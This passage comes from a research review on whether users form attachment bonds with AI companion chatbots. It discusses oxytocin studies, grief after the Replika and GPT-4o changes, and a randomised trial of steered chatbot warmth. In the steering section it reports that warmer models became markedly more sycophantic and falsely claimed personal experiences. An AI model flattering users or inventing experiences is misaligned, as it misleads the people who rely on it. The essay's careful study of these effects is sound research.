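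Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, used a stronger design, in which the same people spent time with both a robot and a living animal. Nineteen female students had 12 sessions over a month with a Labrador and 12 over another month with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in random order. The researchers measured how much oxytocin changed during the first, sixth and last sessions. Over the month, the change became more positive for dogs and more negative for AIBO. But the difference was not significant at any single session, and the comparison for the last one included only eight women. The students also reported being about one standard deviation more attached to the dog than to AIBO.

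Other studies have linked robots to both lower and higher oxytocin. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* found that oxytocin fell in people who touched a robot seal but not in a control group. Those with the lowest levels at the end were the most willing to meet the seal again. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar laboratory had raised everyone's oxytocin and that the seal put people at ease. In *The Potential of a Robot Presence in Close Relationship*, people's oxytocin after painful heat was about half a standard deviation higher when a robot was with them than when it was not. But they had first talked with someone through the robot, so a human voice may have contributed.

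Oxytocin can apparently rise with both closeness and stress, and fall when someone relaxes, which is another reason not to treat a single reading as a sign of bonding. Popular claims that chatbots "release oxytocin" usually cite no measurement of the hormone in chatbot users. In the closest human comparison, text messages from a loving mother did not raise oxytocin above the level found with no contact.

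### Brain responses to approval from a machine

A message on a screen can act as a social reward without voice or touch, even when it is a single symbol. *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the “Like” Feature on Brain Activity*, a 2025 review, reports that receiving "likes" on social media engages the striatum, which includes the accumbens. But likes may be rewarding because people believe they come from other people.

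Researchers have begun to test how much the supposed source of feedback matters. In *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (2026), 40 people received positive, neutral and negative feedback about themselves. The feedback was random, but the researchers attributed it to a person, ChatGPT or an AI they described as conscious. They recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp and predicted that feedback from the person would have the strongest effect. As the title indicates, the response to feedback from the supposedly conscious AI was altered. What users believe about a chatbot may therefore affect how they react to its praise. But scalp recordings mainly track attention and emotional processing and can't isolate activity in the accumbens, and the participants had no relationship with any of the sources.

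Researchers could adapt the designs of two brain imaging experiments. In *Functional Connectivity During Social Reward Processing in Autistic and Neurotypical Adolescents*, teenagers texted facts about themselves to either a supposed peer or a computer, which then responded with or without interest. The peer was simulated, so the design can separate the effect of an interested reply from the effect of believing that a person sent it. In *Social Closeness and Reward Sensitivity Enhance Corticostriatal Function*, people won money that they shared with a close friend, a stranger or a computer, and they rated winning with the friend as the most emotionally significant. But a computer that receives half the winnings is a poor substitute for a chatbot that someone has talked to every night for a year. A study of companion users would need to compare their responses to the same messages from their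 own chatbot, an unfamiliar chatbot and a human friend.

### Understanding and availability as rewards

Feeling understood may be the main reward a chatbot provides. A user describes a bad day, and the chatbot identifies what hurt and connects it to something she said last week. If that brings relief, two kinds of learning could follow. She should become more likely to confide again, which could become a habit with any chatbot that answers well. She could also come to associate the relief with one companion's name and manner, which should make that companion more attractive to her. Only this second kind of learning resembles the account of pair bonding in voles. Either kind could weaken if she stopped believing that the chatbot understands her.

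Constant availability could strengthen either kind of learning by increasing the number of pairings. Under the simple learning rule applied earlier to voles, the value of a cue after n pairings is

V = λ(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

where λ is again the ceiling and α the learning rate. Suppose that α is 0.02, that a friend offers comfort once a day and that a chatbot offers it five times a day. After 30 days, the friend has reached 45% of the ceiling and the chatbot 95%. If the two kinds of comfort are equally rewarding, the chatbot is far ahead. If the chatbot's comfort can support only 40% as much value as the friend's, it ends up at 0.38 against the friend's 0.45 and can never get past 0.40. Availability can make up for slow learning but not for a weak reward, and nobody has measured how strong a chatbot's reward is. The numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

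Availability may also matter for reasons other than reward. According to attachment theory, people keep track of whether an attachment figure is within reach, especially when they are tired, ill or afraid. A companion that answers at three in the morning could therefore reassure users even on nights when they don't open the app. Khan and Blagrove also discuss social baseline theory, which holds that the brain treats the nearness of trusted people as normal and has to work harder without them. If a chatbot became part of that baseline, the strain of being without it might be more noticeable than the pleasure of using it.

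Researchers could test this with a version of Seltzer's experiment. After a stressful task, users would talk to their own companion, to an unfamiliar chatbot with the same memories, or to nobody. If cortisol fell further with their own companion than with the unfamiliar chatbot, that would be evidence that a particular chatbot can affect a user's body beyond the effect of its memories.

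## What attachment to chatbots looks like in users

Researchers know more about what users of companion chatbots say and do than about what happens in their bodies. Much of the evidence comes from cases where a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people had grown close to. Of the four marks of attachment, distress at loss has the best support and the secure base has the weakest. Researchers have barely tested whether users prefer one particular companion to an equally good alternative, though this matters most for a comparison with voles.

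### Staying close

De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, for anything from minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked to it at lunch or before bed. This frequent contact could come from a wish to stay close to the chatbot or from habit, since a phone is usually within reach.

Ties that last are better evidence of attachment, because the novelty of a new gadget usually wears off within weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 167 shared their chat records, which covered more than a month in 139 cases. The study included only current users and so left out people who had quit after a few days. It therefore shows that some ties last, but not how many.

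In a study that De Freitas describes, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to strangers, acquaintances, colleagues and close friends. They ranked only a close family member higher. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. Replika's design may explain the difference, or people who want a close tie may be more likely to choose Replika. Either way, findings about Replika users don't apply to everyone who talks to a chatbot.

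### Distress when a companion changes

The main evidence on separation distress comes from *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, a 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour by De Freitas and three colleagues. They studied two updates. In February 2023 Replika's owner, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update.

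| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Share of posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The negative share rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT, as one would expect if Replika users were more attached. But Luka, unlike OpenAI, had not announced its change in advance, and it removed a sexual feature, which some users experienced as rejection by a romantic partner. A sudden loss might upset people more than an announced one even if they were equally attached.

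The study also sampled posts rather than people, so a few distressed users could have written many of them, and contented users had little reason to post. The researchers found more signs of poor mental health, and more longing for the old version, among users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure. This fits attachment theory, but someone who is already distraught may also be more likely to describe the chatbot that way.

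People complain when a company spoils any product they like, so the team also tried to separate grief from disappointment. They asked Replika users how disappointed they would be to lose their companion and how much they would mourn it, then asked the same about a pet and a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than anything except a pet, which they expected to mourn most.

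This is the best evidence that users feel something other than a customer's annoyance. However, they were predicting their feelings, and people often overestimate how badly a loss will affect them. That bias would explain the ranking only if it were stronger for companions than for cars. A harder problem is that people reserve the word "mourning" for living things, so the answers may partly show that users put the companion in that category. As Khan and Blagrove point out, owners of robot vacuum cleaners name them, give them a gender and rearrange their homes for them, so people use the language of relationships fairly freely.

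Similar reactions have followed other changes. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling on Reddit all increased immediately after the disruptions. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on an analysis of 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a campaign to bring back GPT-4o, in which users wrote about the model as people write about a dead friend. Posts from a protest campaign will contain more grief than posts from users in general. But the increases after the 30 disruptions make it unlikely that the reaction was peculiar to Replika or to the loss of sexual content.

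### Comfort and confidence

Many people turn to chatbots when they are upset. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 12% had used an AI companion for emotional or mental health support. In another survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote, unprompted, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The researchers had no comparison group, so they can't say what would have happened to those 30 students without Replika, but the students had clearly sought it out when they were in serious distress.

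A safe haven is more than a source of comfort, though. De Freitas also cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and he treats this as a sign of how strong the attachment is. But people aren't attached to a stranger they have just met, so the result shows that this kind of relief doesn't require attachment. To show that a chatbot is a safe haven, researchers would have to find that frightened or distressed users seek out their own companion even when another equally good one is available.

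As evidence of a secure base, De Freitas cites signs that chatbot use has benefits elsewhere in life. In one six-week trial, students with a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. In the teenage survey, 18% used companions to practise social interactions. These findings are encouraging, but people also practise with phrasebooks and flight simulators, so practising with a companion doesn't by itself show that it is a secure base. Rae went to a festival alone with her chatbot's encouragement, which fits the idea of a secure base better than the survey figures do.

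Khan and Blagrove suggest an experiment to test directly whether a robot acts as a secure base. Participants would work on a very hard or insoluble puzzle with their own robot absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging, and also with a matching but unfamiliar robot. If their own robot is a secure base, participants should persist longer when it is there, even if it is silent, and the unfamiliar one should make no difference. The design would work equally well with chatbots. Because it is adapted from studies of dogs and their owners, it would also allow a comparison with a bond that most people accept as real.

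### Two readings of the same evidence

De Freitas holds that users show all four marks and calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". In this view, they draw unusually strong attachment because they reply, seem to understand, validate what users say, don't judge and are always available. The psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues were more sceptical in a 2026 review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they accept that the connections are meaningful to users but find that the studies don't establish attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

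The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Both draw on the survey of student Replika users. De Freitas emphasises the 30 who said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Dolan, in an account of the review, notes that 90% of the students were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is compatible with attachment but doesn't establish it, since a person can also feel supported by a helpline. De Freitas doesn't argue that companion use is an addiction either, so there is little dispute on that point.

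They disagree mainly about how much a missing mark of attachment should count. De Freitas counts the secure base as present, although the evidence for it is tentative. Impram and Szabo's team hold that attachment must serve all four functions, so weak evidence for one leaves the whole claim unproven. The original theory gives the stricter view good support. Khan and Blagrove explain that Mary Ainsworth considered a close, lasting and selective tie an attachment only if the person also gets security from it. Her definition therefore requires the secure base, the mark with the weakest evidence.

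They also differ over self-report. Impram told Dolan that before accepting labels such as "attachment" and "dependence", the team wanted to know what researchers had measured. That concern is reasonable, because Khan and Blagrove cite a review of 30 studies of attachment to robots, all of which used subjective measures. They also found two questionnaires, both called the AI Attachment Scale, that divide attachment into different components.

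Self-report can also miss attachment. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-like behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The gap partly depends on how broadly the researchers defined such behaviour, since thanking a chatbot or telling it about a bad day may not reflect much attachment. Still, better measures might find more attachment in some groups and less in others.

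The third difference is who and what the studies covered. De Freitas relies heavily on committed Replika users and people who post on Reddit. The 12 studies in the review covered physical robots, scripted chatbots and newer systems that generate their own replies, and the reviewers separated these because they offer such different experiences. A finding about someone's first hour with a robot is weak evidence about a person who has confided in the same chatbot for two years. The records of the review's original database search also did not survive, so the team had to recheck its sources and doesn't claim to have found every relevant study.

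Both conclusions could therefore be right about different people. Some long-term Replika users may be attached by any reasonable definition, while most people who chat with an AI are not. Khan and Blagrove take a middle position, classifying the ties that De Freitas's team studied as "affectional", meaning they last, matter to the user and cause distress when broken. They record the remaining criteria as untested rather than failed. This seems the fairest description of the evidence, because users were never offered an alternative, so we can't tell whether they would have refused one.

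De Freitas's claim that users' attachment to AI companions is unusually strong is harder to accept than his claim that it exists. Companions have every feature he lists as intensifying attachment, and pets lack some of them, yet users expected to mourn a pet more than a companion. They also felt closer to a family member than to the companion. The comparison supports the more modest claim that companions draw stronger attachment than other technologies do.

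### One companion or any that behaves alike

Prairie voles choose their partner over a stranger, and a user with a similar bond should choose one chatbot over an equally capable alternative. Hwang and colleagues came close to testing this. They invited people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.AI to talk once a week to Study Bot, a chatbot with no personality of its own that could remember their earlier sessions. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and its prompt contained little beyond instructions to listen and keep its replies short. Of the 110 people who started, 84 were still taking part in the fourth week.

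The table shows how much higher participants rated their own companion than Study Bot on three of the 22 measures, apparently in points on a seven-point scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Relationship intensity, including whether the chatbot is irreplaceable | 0.92* | 1.17* | 0.95* | 0.81* |
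| Withdrawal, or feeling restless without it | 0.65* | 0.65* | 0.73* | 0.64* |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise how quickly people took to the new chatbot. On 16 of the 22 measures, the gap between Study Bot and the participant's own companion first widened and then began to narrow, and the researchers estimate that most of these gaps would have closed after a few more sessions. That estimate extrapolates beyond the data. On nine measures the difference was still significant in week four, and people who disliked Study Bot may have been more likely to drop out, which would make the remaining participants seem keener on it than the full group was.

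In the first week, after a single conversation, participants' attachment to Study Bot was not significantly lower than their attachment to a companion they had used for much longer. They are unlikely to have formed an attachment that quickly. Hwang and colleagues found that people carried their view of their own companion over to the new one, so the questionnaire probably measured a general attitude to chatbots as well as attachment to a particular one, which supports the sceptics' complaint about self-report.

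The other two rows, by contrast, give some evidence of selectivity. Participants consistently regarded their own companion as harder to replace and expected to miss it more. However, the differences were modest, and nobody had to choose between the two. Participants also had a much longer history with their own companion, so they may have valued what it remembered about them.

Khan and Blagrove propose distinguishing these possibilities by offering a user four options: the original companion, the original with its memories erased, a copy with the same memories, and a copy without them. A user who wants only the memories should accept the copy that has them, while a user attached to the individual should still prefer the original. Researchers can't run this test on voles because they can't copy one vole's memories into another.

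Some people have preferred to keep a particular physical robot rather than replace it. After Sony stopped supporting its AIBO robot dogs in 2014, some owners paid an outside firm to repair the one they had rather than get a newer model. Some bomb disposal operators have turned down an identical replacement and asked for their own robot to be repaired.

It is less clear what passing would mean for a chatbot. A companion has no single body, and its replies may come from whichever server is free. Most users could not tell the original from a perfect copy, so they must be attached to a pattern of memories, manner and name. Some act as if they believe this, copying their GPT-4o companions' memories and quirks to other systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, which makes sense only if they think the companion can survive a move. Many of GPT-4o's most devoted users say that nothing else compares, as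 Chen did of her rebuilt ex-boyfriend. But the substitutes they have tried were noticeably different. Their resistance shows that they are selective about how a companion behaves, which is not quite the same as preferring one individual to an identical copy.

The same idea may explain why some updates cause grief and others don't. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* proposes that users form a picture of their companion from its most characteristic features. They can absorb a small change into that picture, but if several important features change at once, they may conclude that the original companion is gone. They grieve and want it back only if they reach that conclusion. The proposal fits what Reddit users wrote but still needs a direct test, such as changing one feature at a time.

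Users' beliefs about who controls the companion could also affect their attachment. Nobre and her colleagues found that people's ideas about their ChatGPT companions depend on how much independent will they think the companion has and how much freedom they think the platform allows it. Someone who thinks the company censors the companion could blame a cold reply on those restrictions rather than on a change in the companion, and stay attached through an update that would drive another user away.

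### Human partners as rivals

Bonded voles attack strangers, so a pair-bond account predicts that attached users will avoid alternatives, including other people. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites a study of almost 3,000 people in which 21% of those who chatted with AI as a romantic partner preferred communicating with AI to communicating with a real person. In the same study, 42% thought AI companions were easier to talk to than people, and 43% thought they were better listeners.

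If about a fifth of romantic users prefer the AI, most do not report that preference. The preference is also about communication, and someone could find an AI easier to talk to while still wanting a human partner. In the survey that De Freitas cites, a third of the teenagers had chosen an AI over a person for a serious conversation, and 31% found talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends. These answers suggest that teenagers, too, can prefer an AI for some conversations without rejecting their friends, much as people do when they choose to talk to a therapist.

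One-time surveys also can't show that the chatbot reduced anyone's interest in people. Those who prefer AI may have found human company difficult long before they tried it. To look for something closer to a vole's hostility, researchers could measure jealousy or, as Khan and Blagrove suggest, offer to transfer the companion's history with the user to somebody else. A user with an exclusive bond should object, although some users would object to protect their privacy. So far, most users' ties to chatbots seem to allow for other relationships, as vole friendships do.

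### Whether the distress fades

A vole's bond seems to weaken during four weeks apart, although the vole still recognises its partner. There is no comparable evidence about chatbot users. The main Reddit analysis covered only 30 days after each update. Forum posts are also a poor way to measure recovery, because people who have got over a loss tend to stop posting about it.

The updates also differ from separation. A separated vole's partner is gone, but Replika users after February 2023 still had their companion, with the same name and face, though it now rejected advances it used to accept. This is more like living with a partner whose personality has changed, and it may produce a different response. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study that interviewed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust and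 their sense of who the companion was, and the grief that followed led them to end the relationship, whereas separated voles search for their partner.

GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026 offers a better comparison. OpenAI had already restored the model once, after the protests of August 2025, so its admirers had a reason to wait for it. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) observe that companies offer users no closure when a relationship with a chatbot ends, which might prolong the grief. Researchers could follow the same people for months and ask whether they still miss the model, whether they have settled on another and, if they can use the old one again, whether it still appeals to them. If the longing declined while the memories stayed clear, that would resemble what happened in voles. But human grief for other people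 often follows the same course, so this would not be specific evidence of a pair bond.

### Who becomes attached

PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey that measured attachment anxiety, a fear of rejection combined with a strong desire for closeness. More anxious people reported more problematic use of chatbots, such as trying and failing to cut back. They also tended to be more emotionally attached to the AI, and the link with problematic use was stronger among people who saw it as humanlike. A companion that is always available and never rejects anyone would obviously appeal to someone who expects other people to leave.

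This result partly depends on what the questionnaires count as a problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that many scales of AI dependence borrow their questions from research on phone or social media addiction and may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who struggles to work without a chatbot could score highly without feeling anything for it. Closeness and dependence may still really overlap. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. The participants came from social media groups about companion chatbots, where the most committed users are likely to gather.

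Loneliness is another possible explanation. Among the student Replika users, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Lonely people may seek out companion chatbots, or the chatbots may make people lonelier. The scoping review cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions.

Users' beliefs about the chatbot also seem to matter. In Hwang and colleagues' survey, users who thought that their companion could plan, remember and act for itself felt more as if they were with a friend. Those who felt this way engaged with it more, and those who engaged more were more attached. The researchers propose that these steps occur in that order. But participants answered all the questions at once, and when the team swapped the two middle steps, about half the pathways still held. Attachment could equally well come first and lead people to see more of a mind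 in their companion.

These differences make it hard to say how an ordinary user would react to losing a chatbot. De Freitas told Boles that the Reddit users may have had fewer friends offline. He suspects that both their circumstances and the design of the apps contributed to their distress, and he expects these users to react more strongly than the average person. Researchers could test this by surveying the same random sample of users before and after the next major update, including those who never post about it.

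## What repeated use does to wanting and liking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of one chatbot for four weeks. This let them test whether the chatbot's behaviour made people attached to it, which surveys of existing users can't show because people choose which chatbot to use and how much. People with the warmer versions were sadder when the conversations ended, even though they enjoyed them slightly less as time went on. Addiction researchers describe a similar split between wanting and liking, but the split is not specific to bonds and was small in this trial.

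### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

The team, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can alter. As a language model processes text, it represents that text as long lists of numbers. The researchers took about 16,000 examples that paired a reply inviting a personal relationship with a reply avoiding one. From these they worked out which change to the numbers makes the first kind of reply more likely. Researchers call such a change a steering vector, and applying it is simple addition:

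a → a + λv

Here a is the list of numbers at one stage of processing, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. At λ = −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it was the ordinary model.

Instructing the chatbot to "be friendly" would have been easier than steering it, but users can override an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while instructed models shifted by about four. The unsteered version was also easy to shift, so the main comparison is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

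Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the dose rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The warm versions therefore probably agreed with people more, so the trial can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of agreement.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. They also gave half of all participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Of those who started talking to the chatbot, 91% were still taking part at the end. A further 1,506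 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

### Enjoyment and sadness over four weeks

| Rating out of 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
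| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |

The gap in engagement between the warm and cold chatbots shrank over the month, and slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold ones. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly four points over the month, while ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points. Participants may have got used to whichever manner they were given. They still found the warm versions more engaging at the end.

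Every Friday, the researchers asked participants how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. They treat the answer as a sign of separation distress and as their measure of wanting. Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, but this rise came from the final week.

That timing makes the increase hard to interpret. Attachment may become noticeable only when a loss is close. But in the first three weeks the question was about a weekend's break, and in the fourth it was about the end of a paid daily routine that nearly everyone said they enjoyed. The increase is therefore weak evidence that attachment grew steadily with use. The six-point difference between warm and cold versions is more reliable, because both groups faced the same ending and received the same pay.

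### Saying goodbye and wanting more

People can easily report feelings they don't act on, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (66 points against 36).

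Overall, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to warm versions than to cold ones. The rate was highest at moderate warmth, but it was also raised at the coldest setting. Of those who said goodbye at the coldest setting, 16% felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% at the other settings. Some people may have said goodbye out of curiosity or politeness, or because they hoped the chatbot would finally say something kind.

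The paper describes people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the figure is an odds ratio, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so those who signed up for a month of daily conversations may have been keener on chatbots, or more conscientious, than those who signed up for one conversation.

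People who used a warm version for a month also rated themselves about six points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, adjusted for their initial answers. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect a month later. This is better evidence that repetition matters than the goodbye rates are, because each study randomly assigned who got a warm chatbot. But these ratings measure intentions, which often don't reliably predict whether people will use an app.

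### How many people wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide a minority who react badly. The team therefore estimated whether each participant's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues say the 23% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell show signals of dependency. That label is too strong for the evidence, because the method counts any rise or fall, however slight, and nobody assessed these people for addiction. Sadness rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both, which is more than the 23% who did. For most people, wanting and liking moved in the same direction.

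For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the split. The published odds imply that it occurred in about 25% of people with warm versions and 21% of people with cold ones, so warmth accounted for only a small share of the cases. The effect was larger when warm chatbots discussed emotional topics, as companion chatbots usually do. Compared with cold chatbots discussing policy, they produced one extra case for every 11 people.

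One extra case in every 23 people would still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users if the split between wanting and liking led to harm, but the trial gives no sign that it did. Gausen (2025) describes the findings as "addiction-like patterns" in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the AI Security Institute. The paper is more cautious, noting that severe dependence means continuing despite harm and suggesting that the more likely harm in a general population is time taken from healthier activities.

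### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot. Enjoyment, sadness at parting, interest in future companionship and seeing the chatbot as a friend all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, the strongest dose. Garbled replies don't seem to explain the drop, since the stronger doses barely affected how coherent the chatbot seemed in a separate study of 297 people.

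Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that asks how an interview went seems attentive, but if it claims to remember being nervous before its own interview, the user knows this is false, which may spoil the effect. This is a plausible guess, but the trial did not vary such claims separately from general friendliness, and it included only two warm doses, too few to locate the peak precisely.

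The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already more than halfway to 0.5, the most effective dose in the trial.

A similar curve appears in the vole research, where moderate doses of oxytocin produced a partner preference and high doses did not. This resemblance isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, because many things work best in moderation. A drug can lose its effect at high doses by acting on additional receptors, while a person can be put off by a chatbot for reasons they could explain.

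### Whether the split points to a pair bond

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge developed the distinction between wanting and liking in research on food and drugs. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths, but they won't go and get it. With repeated use of an addictive drug, cues for the drug can trigger stronger craving while the pleasure stays the same or fades. Later researchers applied the idea to gambling and other behaviour.

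The distinction between wanting and liking applies to motivation in general. A gambler can want to play slot machines more and enjoy them less without caring which machine they play. If chatbots have the same effect on their users, that would show that they can become compelling in the way many rewarding things do. It would not show that the user has bonded with a particular partner, and Kirk and colleagues don't claim that it would.

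The measure of wanting also doesn't quite fit the theory. Robinson and Berridge use "wanting" to mean a cue's pull, which makes an animal approach the cue or work for it. Sadness at an ending is different, and in voles the two depend on partly different chemistry. The trial's closest measure of seeking was reliance, which combined wishing for the chatbot between sessions with having used its information or advice. The warm versions raised reliance by under three points. A better test would leave the chatbot available outside paid hours and record how often people returned to it, or how long they would wait for it.

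Excitement often fades in human couples too, but a sense of being known by the other person usually grows in its place. Here that sense declined, most of all with the warmer chatbots. This is a problem for the conditioned-reward account as well as for an optimistic view of the relationship. If feeling understood is the main reward a chatbot offers, a simple learning rule doesn't explain why attachment would increase while that reward shrank. Perhaps the sadness had another source, such as losing a pleasant routine or having no replacement ready.

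Giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations did not make it more engaging or likeable, and had little effect on attachment. This is surprising if users were bonding with one individual, because a chatbot that knew their history should then have had an advantage over one that started afresh each day. Participants did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm versions felt that it was more tailored to them. Warmth that was not specific to the user may have had much of the effect that a shared history has between people. But each participant had only one chatbot, so the study could not test whether they preferred it to another.

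The researchers took no blood samples or brain scans, so the trial can't link any of these feelings to dopamine, oxytocin or the accumbens. The effects on users' beliefs were among the largest it measured. People with warm versions rated the chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale, though most people still saw it as more of a tool. This difference was present after the first week and did not grow. They also scored 11 points higher on thinking that AI seems conscious. Attachment seems to depend partly on what users believe about a chatbot, so warmth could act through those beliefs as well as through reward.

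### Effects on wellbeing

Using a warm chatbot for four weeks did not measurably change people's emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. The team combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into a score for each. The difference was zero for emotional health and a non-significant 0.04 standard deviations for social health. The estimates are precise enough that an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

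Immediately after a conversation, people felt about 2.5 points better with a warm version than with a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Those who discussed their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, though the difference of 0.06 standard deviations was too small for most people to notice. Compared with people who had a single session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. If that comparison holds, talking about feelings did no harm but brought none of the benefit of debating policy. It may not hold, because people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

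These results apply to ordinary adults who used a chatbot for less than an hour a week because they were paid £12 an hour. Someone who chooses to talk to a companion for five hours a day is using it much more, and for different reasons. The average effect could also be zero because some people benefited and others suffered.

### What other experiments found

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial of similar design, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of a chatbot and kinds of conversation. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an engaging one, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They received $100 for completing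 the study. The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this is a correlation, even though it came from a randomised trial. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier or more dependent people may have talked to it for longer.

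The two trials agree on wellbeing but appear to disagree on attachment. Kirk and colleagues found an effect of warmth, while Fang and colleagues found none for an engaging voice. But the trials manipulated different things, and a lively voice is not the same as a chatbot that talks about itself and takes an interest in the user. Fang and colleagues' OpenAI and MIT trial was also half the size and used a scale of emotional dependence that might miss small differences in sadness at parting.

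Smaller experiments also suggest that a chatbot's comfort is brief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, but the chatbot group was significantly less lonely on four of the seven days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chatting with three weeks of word games and found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. Any effects depended on how human the chatbot seemed to the user, which was related to how much the user wanted company.

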